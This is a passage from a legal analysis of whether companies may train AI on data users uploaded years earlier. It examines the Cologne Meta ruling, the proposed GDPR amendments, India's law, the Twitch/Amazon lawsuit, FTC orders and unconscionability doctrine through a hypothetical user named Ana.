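The opt-out could not help people who appear in someone else's posts. If a friend uploads a group photograph, only the friend can make it private or object to its use, and schools and clubs could not object for their accounts at all. The court acknowledged this but still found for Meta because it thought the intrusion slight and specific harm unlikely. Since these people had neither expected the training nor been able to prevent it, the low estimate of harm must have mattered more to the decision about them than the opt-out.

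That estimate also matters for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which the GDPR generally forbids companies to process on the basis of legitimate interest. The court held that users who posted such information about themselves had made it public. For information about others, it thought the ban would apply only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove the data. It was less sure of this and left open whether to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice in later proceedings.

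The court said much less about purpose limitation. It observed that the association's challenge did not focus on it, and Meta had not relied on Article 6(4). So the decision supports legitimate interest as a legal basis for training on old posts, but gives little guidance on whether the new purpose was compatible with the old one.

### Criticism and defence of the ruling

Paulina Jo Pesch, a German law professor, criticises both the court's procedure and its reasoning in *AI hot mess*. She objects that the court gave too much weight to a one-page press release that the Irish regulator had published the night before the hearing, and to informal statements by a Meta manager. Two people who attended the hearing told her that the judges had said Meta's plan would clearly violate another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how large platforms combine data from different services.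 The judges then decided the opposite, though a court may change its mind after a hearing. One of the two attendees was involved on the losing side, but Pesch reports that the other was an independent observer.

Pesch's objections to the reasoning matter more for old data. The judgment never mentions Llama, the general-purpose model that Meta wanted to train, or the many products that might use it. Pesch thinks the court could not assess the risks without that information, especially as researchers still know little about how much such models memorise. A model may also produce false statements about people in its training data. She concludes that the court allowed Meta to begin training and put off considering the consequences.

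Pesch also points out that an objection does not cover everything about the person who makes it. Meta states in its notice that it may still train on information about objectors in other people's public posts. This weakens the court's reasoning about older posts, where the opt-out had to make up for users not having expected AI training. Pesch nevertheless credits Meta with giving users more control than its rivals do. Users of X learned mainly from a viral post that the AI company of X's owner trained on their posts by default.

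The legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz defended Meta's plan shortly before the ruling, in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* (2025). He argues that regulators who would exclude older posts expect too much of ordinary people, most of whom understand technology only superficially. If companies could use data only in ways that people had understood in advance, he says, almost no new technology could rely on legitimate interest, and search engines would have been illegal in 1998. He adds that people who post publicly know that search engines and scrapers exist, so they should expect some kind of reuse.

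He is right that expectations cannot be a veto, and the court did not treat them as one. But the comparison with search engines is imperfect, because a search engine sends readers to a page and can stop listing it, while a developer cannot easily remove a page from a model. And if people need only expect "some kind of reuse", their expectations will hardly ever count against a company, so including them in the balancing is pointless.

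Barczentewicz also accuses privacy campaigners of inconsistency. He says they seem to accept legitimate interest when a developer scrapes the data of strangers it could not easily contact, yet demand consent from Meta, which can contact its users. He fears that they would then extend the demand to scraping, where nobody could meet it. There is a reasonable explanation for the difference, however. A rescuer may treat an unconscious patient without consent, but a doctor must still ask one who is awake. Meta emailed its users and could have asked for their consent in the same message. The better argument for an opt-out is that most people ignore such emails, so requiring consent would leave Meta with few posts and perhaps an unrepresentative selection. This shows how much Meta gains by treating silence as consent, but not that the silent users agreed.

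### Interim decisions and what followed

The Cologne court ruled only on an injunction, after a summary examination of the facts. The privacy group noyb explained the same day, in *Meta AI* (2025), that the final decision would come in the main proceedings. Meta began training on 27 May 2025. Hamburg's commissioner had said he would start an urgent procedure against Meta, but he dropped the plan in favour of a common European position.

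The Dutch foundation SOMI then asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to stop the training. On 12 August 2025 the court dismissed the application for lack of urgency, because SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April but had applied only on 27 June. Pesch finds this unconvincing, because Meta kept changing its account of what it would use, and because a request to stop training already under way differs from a request to prevent it. Since the dismissal rested on urgency, it was not a second endorsement of Meta's legal basis. The main Cologne proceedings appear to have produced no judgment by December 2026.

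### Article 88c

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The new article said that companies may process personal data for legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI, "where appropriate". The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the wording. The article made exceptions where other laws explicitly require consent and where the person's interests prevail, particularly if the person is a child. Companies would also have to limit the data they selected, protect any personal data a model retained, tell people more about the processing and give them an unconditional right to object.

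The Commission's proposal would have confirmed the company's legal basis and strengthened the individual's right to object. An ordinary objection under the GDPR must rest on the person's particular situation, and a company can override it if it has compelling grounds. Under Article 88c, Ana could have objected without giving a reason, but she would have had to learn of the plan first.

The Council, which represents the member states, initially opposed the article and said so explicitly in its second compromise text of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A draft of 21 May deleted the article and moved much of its content to a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but does not bind as an article does. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, notes that the draft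 also dropped the unconditional right to object. Without the clearer legal basis for developers or the stronger safeguard for users, both groups were left with the ordinary balancing test and Opinion 28/2024.

On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on a negotiating position that would put a provision on AI training back into the body of the GDPR. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new "Article 88 bis" would allow companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Austria's Green party, the Grüne (2026), had attacked a leaked draft in September because it would let companies train AI on everything they had ever collected, including what people typed into social networks decades ago.

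That may overstate the change. The new article refers to the existing provision on legitimate interest, which includes the balancing test, so a company would presumably still have to show that its users' interests do not outweigh its own. The change would make it much harder to argue that AI training can never be a legitimate interest, but the Cologne court and the Board had already rejected that argument. For old data, it matters more whether people can object unconditionally and how companies must inform them.

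The text is not yet law. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) found the camps in the European Parliament still far apart in early October. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission.

### India's narrower grounds

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no general ground of legitimate interest that would let a company weigh its commercial interests against a person's rights. A company needs either consent or one of the "legitimate uses" listed in the Act, such as medical emergencies, certain state functions and purposes for which a person has voluntarily supplied her data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats these legitimate uses as a separate ground. Rules issued in November 2025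 gave companies eighteen months to comply with most of the Act.

An Indian photo site that wanted to train on private albums would have to consider what its users had agreed to. If they consented before the Act, the site must send them a notice and may then continue the existing processing until they withdraw consent. This helps the site keep storing pictures, but it does not extend users' consent for storage to training.

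India's data protection Act does not apply to personal data that a person has made public herself, so it would not cover most of the posts in the Cologne case. India therefore protects private data more strictly than the EU does in this respect, but gives much less protection to someone who posted publicly in 2012. In the United States, much depends on what the company's privacy policy promised.

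### Ana in the European Union

Suppose Ana lives in the EU and her photo site licenses its archive to the AI developer in 2025. The site needs a legal basis to share her pictures, and the developer needs one to train on them. Her acceptance of the 2012 terms would not count as specific consent to either, even if a court upheld the licence under contract law and the EU's Unfair Terms Directive. Both companies would probably rely on legitimate interest instead.

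They could easily show a commercial interest. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that such an interest can be legitimate, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. But the court pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. Ana's site could do the same. The developer could also buy pictures from contributors who have consented, as customers of Defined.ai do, though it would pay more. Meta persuaded the Cologne court that it needed its own users' posts to learn regional customs, but a developer that simply wants many photographs has a weaker case.

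The outcome of the balancing depends largely on how the site behaves. If it licensed only public pictures, removed identifying details, told Ana who the buyer was and gave her six weeks to refuse, it would have a fair chance under the Cologne reasoning, even though nobody in 2012 could have expected the deal. The transfer to another company would still count against it. If the archive included private albums, or if the site announced the sale only afterwards, the main reasons that helped Meta would be missing. The compatibility test also weighs against licensing private albums, since people who store family pictures privately have little reason to expect their host to supply them to someone else.

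Ana's chance to object also depends on whether the message reaches her. The Cologne case concerned active accounts, but she may have stopped using the site years ago and changed her email address. Her sister, who appears in half the pictures, never had an account, so she would receive no message.

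## Changing the terms after the data was given

If Ana lives in the United States, her photo site does not need the kind of legal basis that Europe requires, because the country has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Some states give residents rights over their data, but a dispute about old pictures usually depends on what the contract allowed and whether the company could change it.

A court would have to decide whether the old wording licensed AI training. If it did, the site needs nothing more. If it did not, the site must show that newer terms bind Ana and that they apply to pictures she uploaded before those terms existed. New terms can bind a user for future uploads without giving the site any further rights over what she uploaded in 2012.

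### When new terms bind, and how far back they reach

Most terms of service let the company change them. Twitch's 2022 *Términos de servicio* let the video-streaming company amend its terms by posting new ones, and anyone who kept using the service accepted them. Users in South Korea had a right to reasonable notice of material changes, usually at least 30 days, so Twitch could evidently have offered notice elsewhere too.

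American courts do not always enforce such clauses. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), the telephone company Talk America posted new terms on its website, and a customer kept using the service for four years without knowing about them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the new terms did not bind him, because a customer has no duty to keep checking a website for changes. Its later rulings on online contracts require reasonably conspicuous notice and a clear sign of agreement. A screen that the user must click through can meet that test, but a new date at the top of a web page probably cannot.

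Good notice of a change does not settle whether it applies to earlier events. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a customer complained that the video-rental chain had passed her film choices to Facebook, and Blockbuster tried to send the dispute to arbitration under its terms. A federal court in Texas refused because Blockbuster could change the terms whenever it liked and apply the changes to earlier disputes, so its own promise to arbitrate did not bind it. The case concerned arbitration, not a licence over data, but it shows why an unlimited power to rewrite a contract can count against the company that holds it. According to Goldman, the company's attempt to amend its terms also mostly failed in *Pierce v. Photobucket*, the dispute closest to Ana's.

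### The lawsuit against Twitch and Amazon

Twitch, which Amazon bought in 2014, lets people broadcast live video while their viewers write in a chat. On 12 August 2026 Twitch announced a setting that lets streamers stop their channels from being used to train Amazon's generative AI. 404 Media's *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI* reported that training was on by default and that the control was at the bottom of the security settings. The training material includes streams, recordings, clips, chats, and the pictures and text on a channel's page, according to PPC Land's *Twitch and Amazon sued over 2 years of undisclosed AI training* (2026). People who write in someone else's chat cannot opt out, because the channel's owner decides for everyone there.

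On 20 August Warren Pandiscia, who had streamed on Twitch for about ten years, sued Twitch and Amazon in a federal court in San Francisco. He wants to represent every creator whose content was used to train Amazon's AI without consent, a group he says probably numbers in the millions. No court has yet tested his allegations.

Pandiscia alleges that Twitch rewrote its terms of service and its privacy notice on the day it announced the setting. The table lists the changes as he describes them.

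| Subject | Until 11 August 2026 | From 12 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose attached to the licence | "in connection with monetizing the Twitch Services" | "in connection with Twitch and/or its affiliates' business" |
| Storage of content | No comparable clause | By streaming, users direct Twitch to store their content "and every individual piece of it" |
| Uses of personal information | Running the service, security, recommendations, fraud prevention and similar purposes | Also testing and improving technology, including the development of generative AI |

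Records from the monitoring site ConductAtlas give this account some outside support. Its *Twitch may monetize User Content license* (2026) shows that the site had captured the "monetizing" sentence in April, and its *Twitch Privacy Notice* records the August addition to that notice.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Twitch rewrote its licence terms the day it revealed AI training* that Pandiscia treats the rewriting as proof that the old wording never gave Twitch and Amazon the rights they used. He reasons that if Twitch already had the right to train Amazon's models, it had no need to widen the purpose of the licence, and an opt-out would not make sense.

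This inference is weaker than it looks, because companies often rewrite contracts to remove doubt and offer opt-outs to keep customers happy. In *Pastor v. State Farm* (2007), a dispute over car insurance, another federal appeals court refused to treat a company's revision of its policy as evidence of what the old version meant, because that would discourage companies from clarifying their contracts. The decision does not bind a court in California. Pandiscia can also answer that Twitch did more than clarify. "Monetizing the Twitch Services" and "its affiliates' business" describe different businesses, and Amazon's is much larger.

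Each side can find support in Twitch's old licence, which gave Twitch and its sub-licensees an "unrestricted, worldwide, irrevocable" right to copy and modify what users streamed and to create derivative works from it. WpStream's *Twitch's terms of service never mention AI. Read them anyway*, published shortly before the amendment, argued that this already covered AI training, since the drafters had written it to outlast any particular technology. WpStream sells video hosting to people who might leave Twitch, so it had an interest in alarming them, but its reading is plausible. FindLaw expects the defendants to argue similarly that creators consented even if the terms did not mention AI.

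Much then depends on the sentence "Twitch can exercise these rights in connection with monetizing the Twitch Services". Pandiscia reads it as a limit on those rights. Twitch could read it as one example of how it may use them, since the word is "can" rather than "can only". The terms' history supports the second reading. The 2022 edition contained the same broad grant without this sentence, which Pandiscia dates to the version of October 2023 and later. If the sentence is a limit, Twitch gave up a large part of its licence by adding it. Streams from before the addition may also fall under the earlier wording, which lacks the sentence.

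The deletion clause is more useful to Pandiscia. Twitch's rights over a stream end when the creator deletes it or closes the account. The exceptions cover copies that other users have made, Twitch's own promotional uses and the time it needs to clear its backups. They do not mention AI training. Pandiscia argues that the right to end the licence becomes useless once Amazon has put a stream into its training data.

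Twitch could reply that deletion ends its permission for the future but does not undo what it did while the licence was in force. That argument would protect training it had already finished, but not the use of a deleted stream to train the next model. It would also leave most of the proposed class with no claim under this clause, unless they had deleted something.

Pandiscia also relies on Twitch's rules against data mining and scraping, which he says led creators to believe that nobody would copy their streams in bulk. This argument seems less persuasive, because those rules restrict users and outsiders.

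According to PPC Land, Twitch's privacy notice made two relevant promises both before and after the change. Twitch said it would get the consent of the people affected before making its policies materially less protective of information it had already collected. It also said it would notify them and let them refuse before it shared their information with third parties. Pandiscia alleges that Twitch broke both promises.

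The commitment about information already collected supports him more than the timing of the amendments does, because it directly addresses whether new terms apply to old data. Twitch would find it hard to describe a setting it switched on for everyone as consent. PC Gamer's *Twitch hit with class-action lawsuit over Amazon AI training* quotes the allegation that Twitch sent no email and displayed no pop-up before switching the setting on. Asked why the default was on, Twitch's chief product officer, Mike Minton, said, "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt in." Twitch might still argue that public broadcasts are not the kind of information the notice protects, or that its parent company is not a third party.

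It is also unclear what Amazon has trained on. At an event in 2024, Minton answered "Yeah, for sure" when someone asked whether Amazon used Twitch to train AI models, though he described the work as prototyping. In August 2026 he said he did not know what Amazon had used. Pandiscia alleges, without direct evidence so far, that Twitch videos were used to train Nova Reel, Amazon's video generator. Any training before 12 August has to be covered by the old terms, unless Twitch can show that the new ones apply retroactively.

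Pandiscia claims breach of express and implied contracts, unjust enrichment and violation of California's unfair competition law. He seeks damages, the surrender of profits and an order restricting the training. He makes no copyright claim because streamers do not normally register their broadcasts with the US Copyright Office. Stanciuc reported that Twitch and Amazon had not filed a response as of 24 August 2026.

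### The Federal Trade Commission and old data

The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and can act even when a company has kept to its contract. Its approach to retroactive changes goes back to its case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to share customers' information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, then rewrote its policy to permit this. The FTC alleged that Gateway had deceived customers by breaking its promise, and treated them unfairly by applying the new policy to information collected under the old one.

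Under the 2004 settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. It also had to get people's express agreement before applying a material change in its terms to information it already held. The FTC was still applying this rule in 2023, when it made a similar allegation against the genetic-testing company 1Health.io, which had widened the range of businesses that might receive its customers' data.

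In February 2024 the FTC applied the idea to AI, warning that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data to train AI and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy. The FTC's approach is stricter than the Cologne court's approach to Meta. The court accepted a clear announcement and an easy opt-out for old posts, whereas Gateway had to get its customers' consent first.

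The FTC has also ordered companies to delete models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete the pictures it should not have kept and the models it had built with users' photos. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of training algorithms on customers' videos without proper consent. Ring's terms had mentioned product improvement and development, but the FTC did not think this dense text amounted to consent. The settlement required Ring to delete models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

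These orders are the nearest American equivalent to giving the data back. They remove the company's reason to train on data first and defend the use later, which a small payment would not. But a model that mixes one group's data with millions of other people's is worth far more than the part the company should not have used, so deleting it can be a severe penalty for a limited wrong. Because the companies settled, no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning in their cases.

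It is uncertain how far the FTC would now act against companies that quietly change their terms. Its 2024 warning was guidance, which a later commission need not follow. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. That December, the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, though that order concerned fake reviews, not old data. The OkCupid settlement of March 2026 shows that the FTC still pursues companies over privacy promises, but OkCupid paid no penalty, and the FTC accused it of breaking its policy rather than rewriting it. A company that quietly changes its terms still runs a legal risk, but the risk depends heavily on who leads the agency.

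### Enforcing only what both sides understood

American courts commonly treat a privacy policy as part of a contract once a user has clicked "I agree". Kar and Yu (2025), in *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy*, argue that the courts have drifted away from what a contract is. Courts extended old rules to online text in small steps that each seemed reasonable, until the word "contract" covered pages that one side wrote and the other never read. They call such text "pseudo-contract".

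There is strong evidence that people do not read the terms they agree to. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), cited by Kar and Yu, found that only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, and that most of those read little of it. If a company can change its terms, even someone who did read them would have to keep checking for changes.

Kar and Yu propose *shared meaning analysis*, in which a court would treat the disputed text as part of the contract if, and only if, the company communicated it cooperatively enough for both sides to have a common understanding of it. Repeated clicks by the user would not make up for a failure to do so. For example, someone who accepts cookies on Burger King's website while ordering a Whopper has not agreed to the long legal text behind the link. Kar and Yu oppose a blanket refusal to treat privacy policies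 as contracts, because they think people should remain free to make real agreements about their data. They also think judges could adopt the method without new legislation, since courts applying traditional contract law already look for the parties' common meaning.

The method resembles Millum and Bromwich's account of consent, and it would bring the scope of a contract much closer to the scope of moral consent. If Twitch took "derivative works" to include AI models, it would find it hard to show that streamers understood the phrase the same way. It would be even harder to show a shared understanding of a new clause that Twitch posted without telling anyone.

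But it could also weaken Pandiscia's best argument. He relies on a promise in a privacy notice that most streamers probably never opened, so it is hard to say that they and Twitch shared an understanding of it. A court could still hold a company to text it wrote while protecting users from text they had no real chance to understand. That seems fair, since Twitch chose to make the promise, but it rests on responsibility for one's own words rather than on shared meaning. The FTC's approach avoids this difficulty because the agency can treat a broken promise as deceptive without deciding whether it was part of a contract.

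Companies would also lose some freedom to adapt their terms. *Contracting for Personal Data* (Davis and Marotta-Wurgler, 2019) compared a hand-collected set of privacy policies from several online markets before and after the GDPR took effect. Compliance varied between markets in ways that made commercial sense, which suggests that companies use the flexibility of contracts even under mandatory rules. This is a reason not to impose identical terms on a dating app and a news site. But a company can adapt its terms to its market and still explain the important ones, so the need for flexibility is a poor reason to enforce terms that users do not understand.

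Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, accept the reform but doubt it would be enough. They expect companies to respond by putting their most valuable demands into short, plain requests. Many people would still not read these, and might let AI agents refuse terms for them. CLAUDETTE, an early example of such software trained on fifty consumer contracts, detected about 80% of potentially unfair clauses. Pasquale and Carter also fear that large technology companies would distribute their own agents that accept lenient terms, and would use their app stores to make stricter agents hard to find.

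They see a further problem even when people understand the request. A bank might offer each customer a small discount for permission to track what they do in other apps. Each customer might reasonably accept, yet the bank could earn far more from the combined data than the discounts cost. Clear terms resolve the scope objection but not the sharing objection.

Most of these proposals address future agreements. An AI agent could refuse a photo site's new terms next year, but it could not renegotiate what its owner accepted in 2012. Kar and Yu's method is more useful for old data, because a court can apply it to a contract that already exists.

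### Ana in the United States

Ana's licence let the site use her pictures "to operate and improve the service". It is much narrower than Twitch's grant and does not mention derivative works, sub-licensees or affiliates. A court that looked for shared meaning would almost certainly find that the licence did not cover a sale to an outside AI developer, and an ordinary reading of the words supports the same conclusion.

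Suppose the site posted new terms in 2024 that allowed such sales. If Ana had stopped using it years before and never saw them, *Douglas* suggests that they would not bind her. If she logged in to download her old pictures and had to click "I accept" first, the site would have a much better argument that they did. But her click might apply only to what she uploaded afterwards. For the 2012 pictures, the FTC's approach would require the site to ask her separately and specifically whether it may license them for AI training. If she said yes, she would have really agreed on any of the accounts above.

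If the site went ahead without asking, Ana would still have trouble enforcing her rights. She cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the site received only $0.60 for her pictures, so hardly any lawyer would take her case on its own. She would need a class action, which the site's terms might forbid, or an agency willing to act.

If Ana had accepted wording as broad as Google's in 2012, the site might not need new terms. A court could hold that she had licensed the sale from the start, and she would then have to argue that the bargain itself was too unfair to enforce.

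## Unconscionability, mistake and changed circumstances in contract law

Courts rarely release someone from a contract because it turned out badly. They may make an exception if the deal was grossly unfair from the start, if both sides made it under a false belief or, in some countries, if later events disrupted it. Ana would need one of these exceptions if she had accepted a licence as broad and permanent as Google's in 2012. The rest of this section assumes that she did.

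### What makes a bargain unconscionable

A court can refuse to enforce a bargain as unconscionable if one side made it unfairly and it grossly favours that side. In the best-known American case, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on instalments from Walker-Thomas Furniture in Washington, DC, between 1957 and 1962. A clause in the printed contracts spread each payment across everything she still owed the shop for, so she would own none of those goods until she had paid for all of them. She had paid about $1,400 of $1,800 when she defaulted after buying a $515 stereo, and the company tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957. It knew she was supporting seven children on $218 a month from the government.

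The United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, in *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965), held that a court may refuse to enforce a contract that combines "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party with terms unreasonably favourable to the other. The lower courts had made no findings on either point, so the appeals court sent the case back instead of striking out the disputed clause itself. A dissenting judge thought that Williams had understood her position, and added that shops selling on credit to poor customers take large risks and set their prices to match.

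In *Upgrading Unconscionability*, Boliek (2022) traces the modern names for the two parts of the unconscionability test to the law professor Arthur Leff. *Procedural* unconscionability is unfairness in how the parties made the deal, such as hidden terms or a lack of choice. *Substantive* unconscionability is unfairness in the terms themselves. Most American courts require both, but many accept less of one when there is more of the other.

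Ana could show some procedural unfairness. The site wrote the licence, she could not negotiate it and she probably never read it. But she was not desperate, and she could have kept her pictures on her own computer. She would therefore need to show that the terms were very unfair, which is harder because the site stored her pictures for free.

Canadian law would help her more. David Heller delivered food in Toronto for UberEats and earned 400 to 600 Canadian dollars a week. He tried to sue Uber over whether he and other drivers were its employees, but he had clicked to accept a standard contract that sent all disputes to arbitration in the Netherlands. He later learned that starting arbitration would cost almost 15,000 US dollars, most of his yearly income. In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the arbitration clause was unconscionable and therefore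 invalid.

The majority required unequal bargaining power and an "improvident" bargain, meaning one that unduly benefits the stronger side or unduly harms the weaker one. Uber did not have to know that it was exploiting anyone. The majority also said that how a court assesses improvidence depends on what went wrong in the bargaining. If the weaker party was desperate, the court should ask whether the stronger one gained too much. If she did not understand an important term, the court should ask whether the term defeats her reasonable expectations or unfairly surprises her.

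Ana belongs to the second group. She would have to prove only that someone who joined a photo site in 2012 would have been unfairly surprised by what the licence allowed, not that the site made an excessive profit. Many users probably would have been surprised that the site could pass their family pictures to any partner, for any new product, forever.

It is unclear how far the decision extends beyond facts as extreme as Heller's. A Harvard Law Review comment, also called *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021), describes the result as predictable given how much arbitration would have cost Heller. Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid, but only because it denied Heller access to justice. He thought the majority had expanded unconscionability so far that nobody could be sure which contracts courts would enforce. Justice Côté, dissenting, objected that if dense standard terms are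 enough to make a party vulnerable, the vulnerability requirement means almost nothing.

### Why later value does not make a contract unfair

Courts judge whether a contract is unconscionable by the circumstances at the time the parties made it. The court in *Williams* adopted this rule, which also appears in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that almost every American state has enacted. The majority in *Heller* agreed that the doctrine does not help people escape an agreement that became a hardship only later.

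There are good reasons for the rule. If later prices could make a contract unfair, a court could reopen almost any long agreement, and nobody could rely on one. The side that gained would also have had no way to avoid the unfairness, since it could not have known about it.

The rule defeats most complaints about the value of data for AI. In 2012 the photo site gave Ana storage that cost it money, in return for permission that had little apparent commercial value. Its deal with an AI developer thirteen years later could not make that exchange unfair. Williams and Heller, by contrast, complained about burdens that already existed when they agreed but were hidden by their contracts. The furniture clause put Williams's earlier purchases at risk whenever she bought something new, and Heller's arbitration fee was already in the published rules when he clicked to accept.

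A user has a better argument if the company already knew what the data was worth. Google knew in 2007 that calls to its free telephone directory could train speech models, so a court could take that value into account without using hindsight. But each caller exchanged a few seconds of speech for a phone number they wanted, and that trade would be hard to call grossly one-sided.

The time-of-contract rule still allows complaints about terms that were one-sided regardless of later events. A blank cheque is a bad bargain on the day someone signs it, even if nobody knows what amount the holder will fill in. Ana's licence was free, permanent and open to uses that neither side could name. The site could close her account or shut down at any time, but she could never end the licence. A judge could have seen this in 2012 without knowing anything about AI. The later deal helps show what the clause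 permitted, but it does not measure how unfair the clause was.

The site could answer that it needed broad permission to copy, resize and display pictures, and that asking about each new feature would be impractical. It could add that the licence was not exclusive, so Ana could still sell her pictures to anyone else. These are reasonable arguments for broad permission to run the site, but much weaker ones for permanent permission, because Twitch manages with rights over a stream that mostly end when its creator deletes it. The site would also still have to explain why it needed to supply pictures to other companies.

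A court that agreed with Ana could remove the unconscionable clause, or limit how the site uses it, and keep the rest of the contract. The Uniform Commercial Code allows this, and courts have applied similar rules to services. The court could therefore let the site keep hosting her pictures but bar it from licensing them to an AI developer. That would protect her from future deals, but it would not by itself give her a share of what the site had already earned.

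### Whether the doctrine suits data terms

Boliek thinks American lawyers should challenge data terms as unconscionable much more often. Like Williams's contract, these terms are non-negotiable, hard to understand and written by the stronger side. She argues that legislatures cannot foresee every abusive practice and that statutes soon fall behind new technology, whereas judges can apply a flexible doctrine to terms the legislature did not anticipate. Each successful claim would also warn other companies.

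To test whether such claims can succeed, Boliek examined 814 decisions that cited either *Williams* or a leading Californian case of 1982. She reports success rates of 14.8% and 5.3% for the two groups when the disputed term was not about arbitration. These figures understate how often such claims win, because she divides the successes by all decisions that cited the case, including repeated decisions and those about arbitration. Courts decided 327 claims about terms other than arbitration, and 78 of them succeeded, or about 24%. Such claims are therefore far from hopeless, but this rate is weak evidence of how claims about photo licences would fare. Boliek acknowledges that most lawyers had not yet used the doctrine effectively on data privacy.

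Boliek's comparison of TikTok with *Heller* shows the difficulty. In 2020 parents sued TikTok over data it had collected from children, and the company settled for $92 million in 2021. The parents relied on privacy laws, but she believes they could also have argued unconscionability. She says that if TikTok's privacy policy allowed it to send the data to China, the policy had a worse effect than Uber's arbitration clause, because it barred litigation completely. But the parents could still go to court, even if they might have lost because the policy permitted the transfer, whereas Heller could not afford to have his claim heard at all.

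Boliek also suggests that state legislatures define unconscionability for digital contracts. Much would depend on how they define it. Ohio's consumer law lists seven circumstances for courts to consider, most of which concern what the seller knew. In *Frank v. WNB Group* (2019), movers dropped a customer's ceramic fountain, and he lost his claim under this law because he could not show that they had knowingly misled him. A similar law for data would not help Ana, since her photo site did not know in 2012 that AI developers would want her pictures. The Canadian approach would suit her better because it does not require knowledge on the company's part.

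*Consumer Protection and the Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense*, which Takhshid co-wrote for the Texas Law Review, argues that consumer advocates rely too much on unconscionability. The essay presents the doctrine as a remedy for shocking injustice in a particular bargain. Most objectionable standard terms are not shocking when a judge looks at a single customer's deal, because the harm comes from the effect of the same term on millions of people.

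The essay's main example is *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2011. Vincent and Liza Concepcion had paid $30.22 in tax on a mobile phone advertised as free, and their contract banned class actions. California's courts treated such bans as unconscionable, but the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode this rule. The essay criticises much of the Court's reasoning but agrees that the rule was not really about unconscionability. The Concepcions' contract was arguably quite favourable to them. California's judges objected to a practice that let companies avoid responsibility for cheating many people out of small sums.

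Courts can also refuse to enforce a term on grounds of public policy. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), a hospital had made a patient sign away his right to sue for negligence. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the term, and did not have to find his particular deal shocking to do so. Its reasons included that hospitals provide an essential service and have a decisive bargaining advantage, and that the patient could not pay extra to keep his rights.

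The essay warns that judges may forget about these tools if everyone argues unconscionability. In *Jordan v. Diamond Equipment*, a builder suffered a severe spinal injury when a rented loader tipped over on a slope. The court enforced a clause releasing the rental company from liability, mainly because the parties' bargaining power was not grossly unequal and the builder had signed the contract. Only a dissenting judge considered what would happen if companies that rent out dangerous machines never had to pay for the injuries they cause.

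The essay's criticism fits Ana's case well. Free storage in exchange for pictures that later earned the site $0.60 does not shock the conscience, though it may be wrong for a company to collect 100 million permanent licences this way. Public policy also suits old data better, because it does not require the bargain to have been shockingly unjust when the parties made it.

But a court must find a public policy that the licence offends. The hospital in *Tunkl* tried to escape a duty of care that the law already imposed. For AI training, an American judge would have to find a similar duty in state privacy laws or in the FTC's decisions about retroactive changes. A photo site is also much less essential than a hospital. Ana would do best to argue both public policy and unconscionability, and direct the unconscionability claim at the permanence of the licence instead of the price her pictures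 later fetched.

### The European test

Consumers have to prove less under the EU's Unfair Terms Directive of 1993, which covers terms they did not individually negotiate. Such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. The consumer does not have to show that the term is shocking. An unfair term does not bind her, but the rest of the contract normally continues. Consumer organisations can also challenge a term on behalf of everyone, which is important when one user has only $0.60 at stake.

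European Commission guidance from 2019 applies the Unfair Contract Terms Directive to social media services even when users provide data instead of paying money. In 2018 a Paris court struck out Twitter's worldwide licence over its users' posts, partly because it did not specify precisely enough what Twitter could do with them. The decision rested on French copyright law as well as consumer law, but similarly imprecise wording is common in licences of that period.

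Courts cannot review the fairness of a contract's price or main subject if the company stated it in plain language. A photo site might try to rely on this exception by arguing that its users' data was the price of free storage. It would have to show that it had plainly told them so, which would be difficult if it had advertised itself as free.

Under the directive, courts also judge fairness as of the time of the contract, but they are not limited to what the company actually knew. In *Andriciuc* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice considered Romanians who had borrowed in Swiss francs in 2007 and 2008 while earning their wages in Romanian lei. The franc then almost doubled in value against the leu, and so did the cost of their repayments. The court held that judges must consider everything the bank *could have known* when it made the loans that might affect them later, taking into account its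 expertise in exchange rates. A contract could be unbalanced from the start even if the imbalance became visible only years later.

This standard gives Ana a better argument than one based on what the site knew. By 2012 researchers were training image-recognition systems on ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs from the web that a Princeton team released in 2009. A large photo site with its own engineers could have known that its archive might be useful for the same purpose, but it could hardly have known that programs would generate pictures or that their developers would pay for archives like its own.

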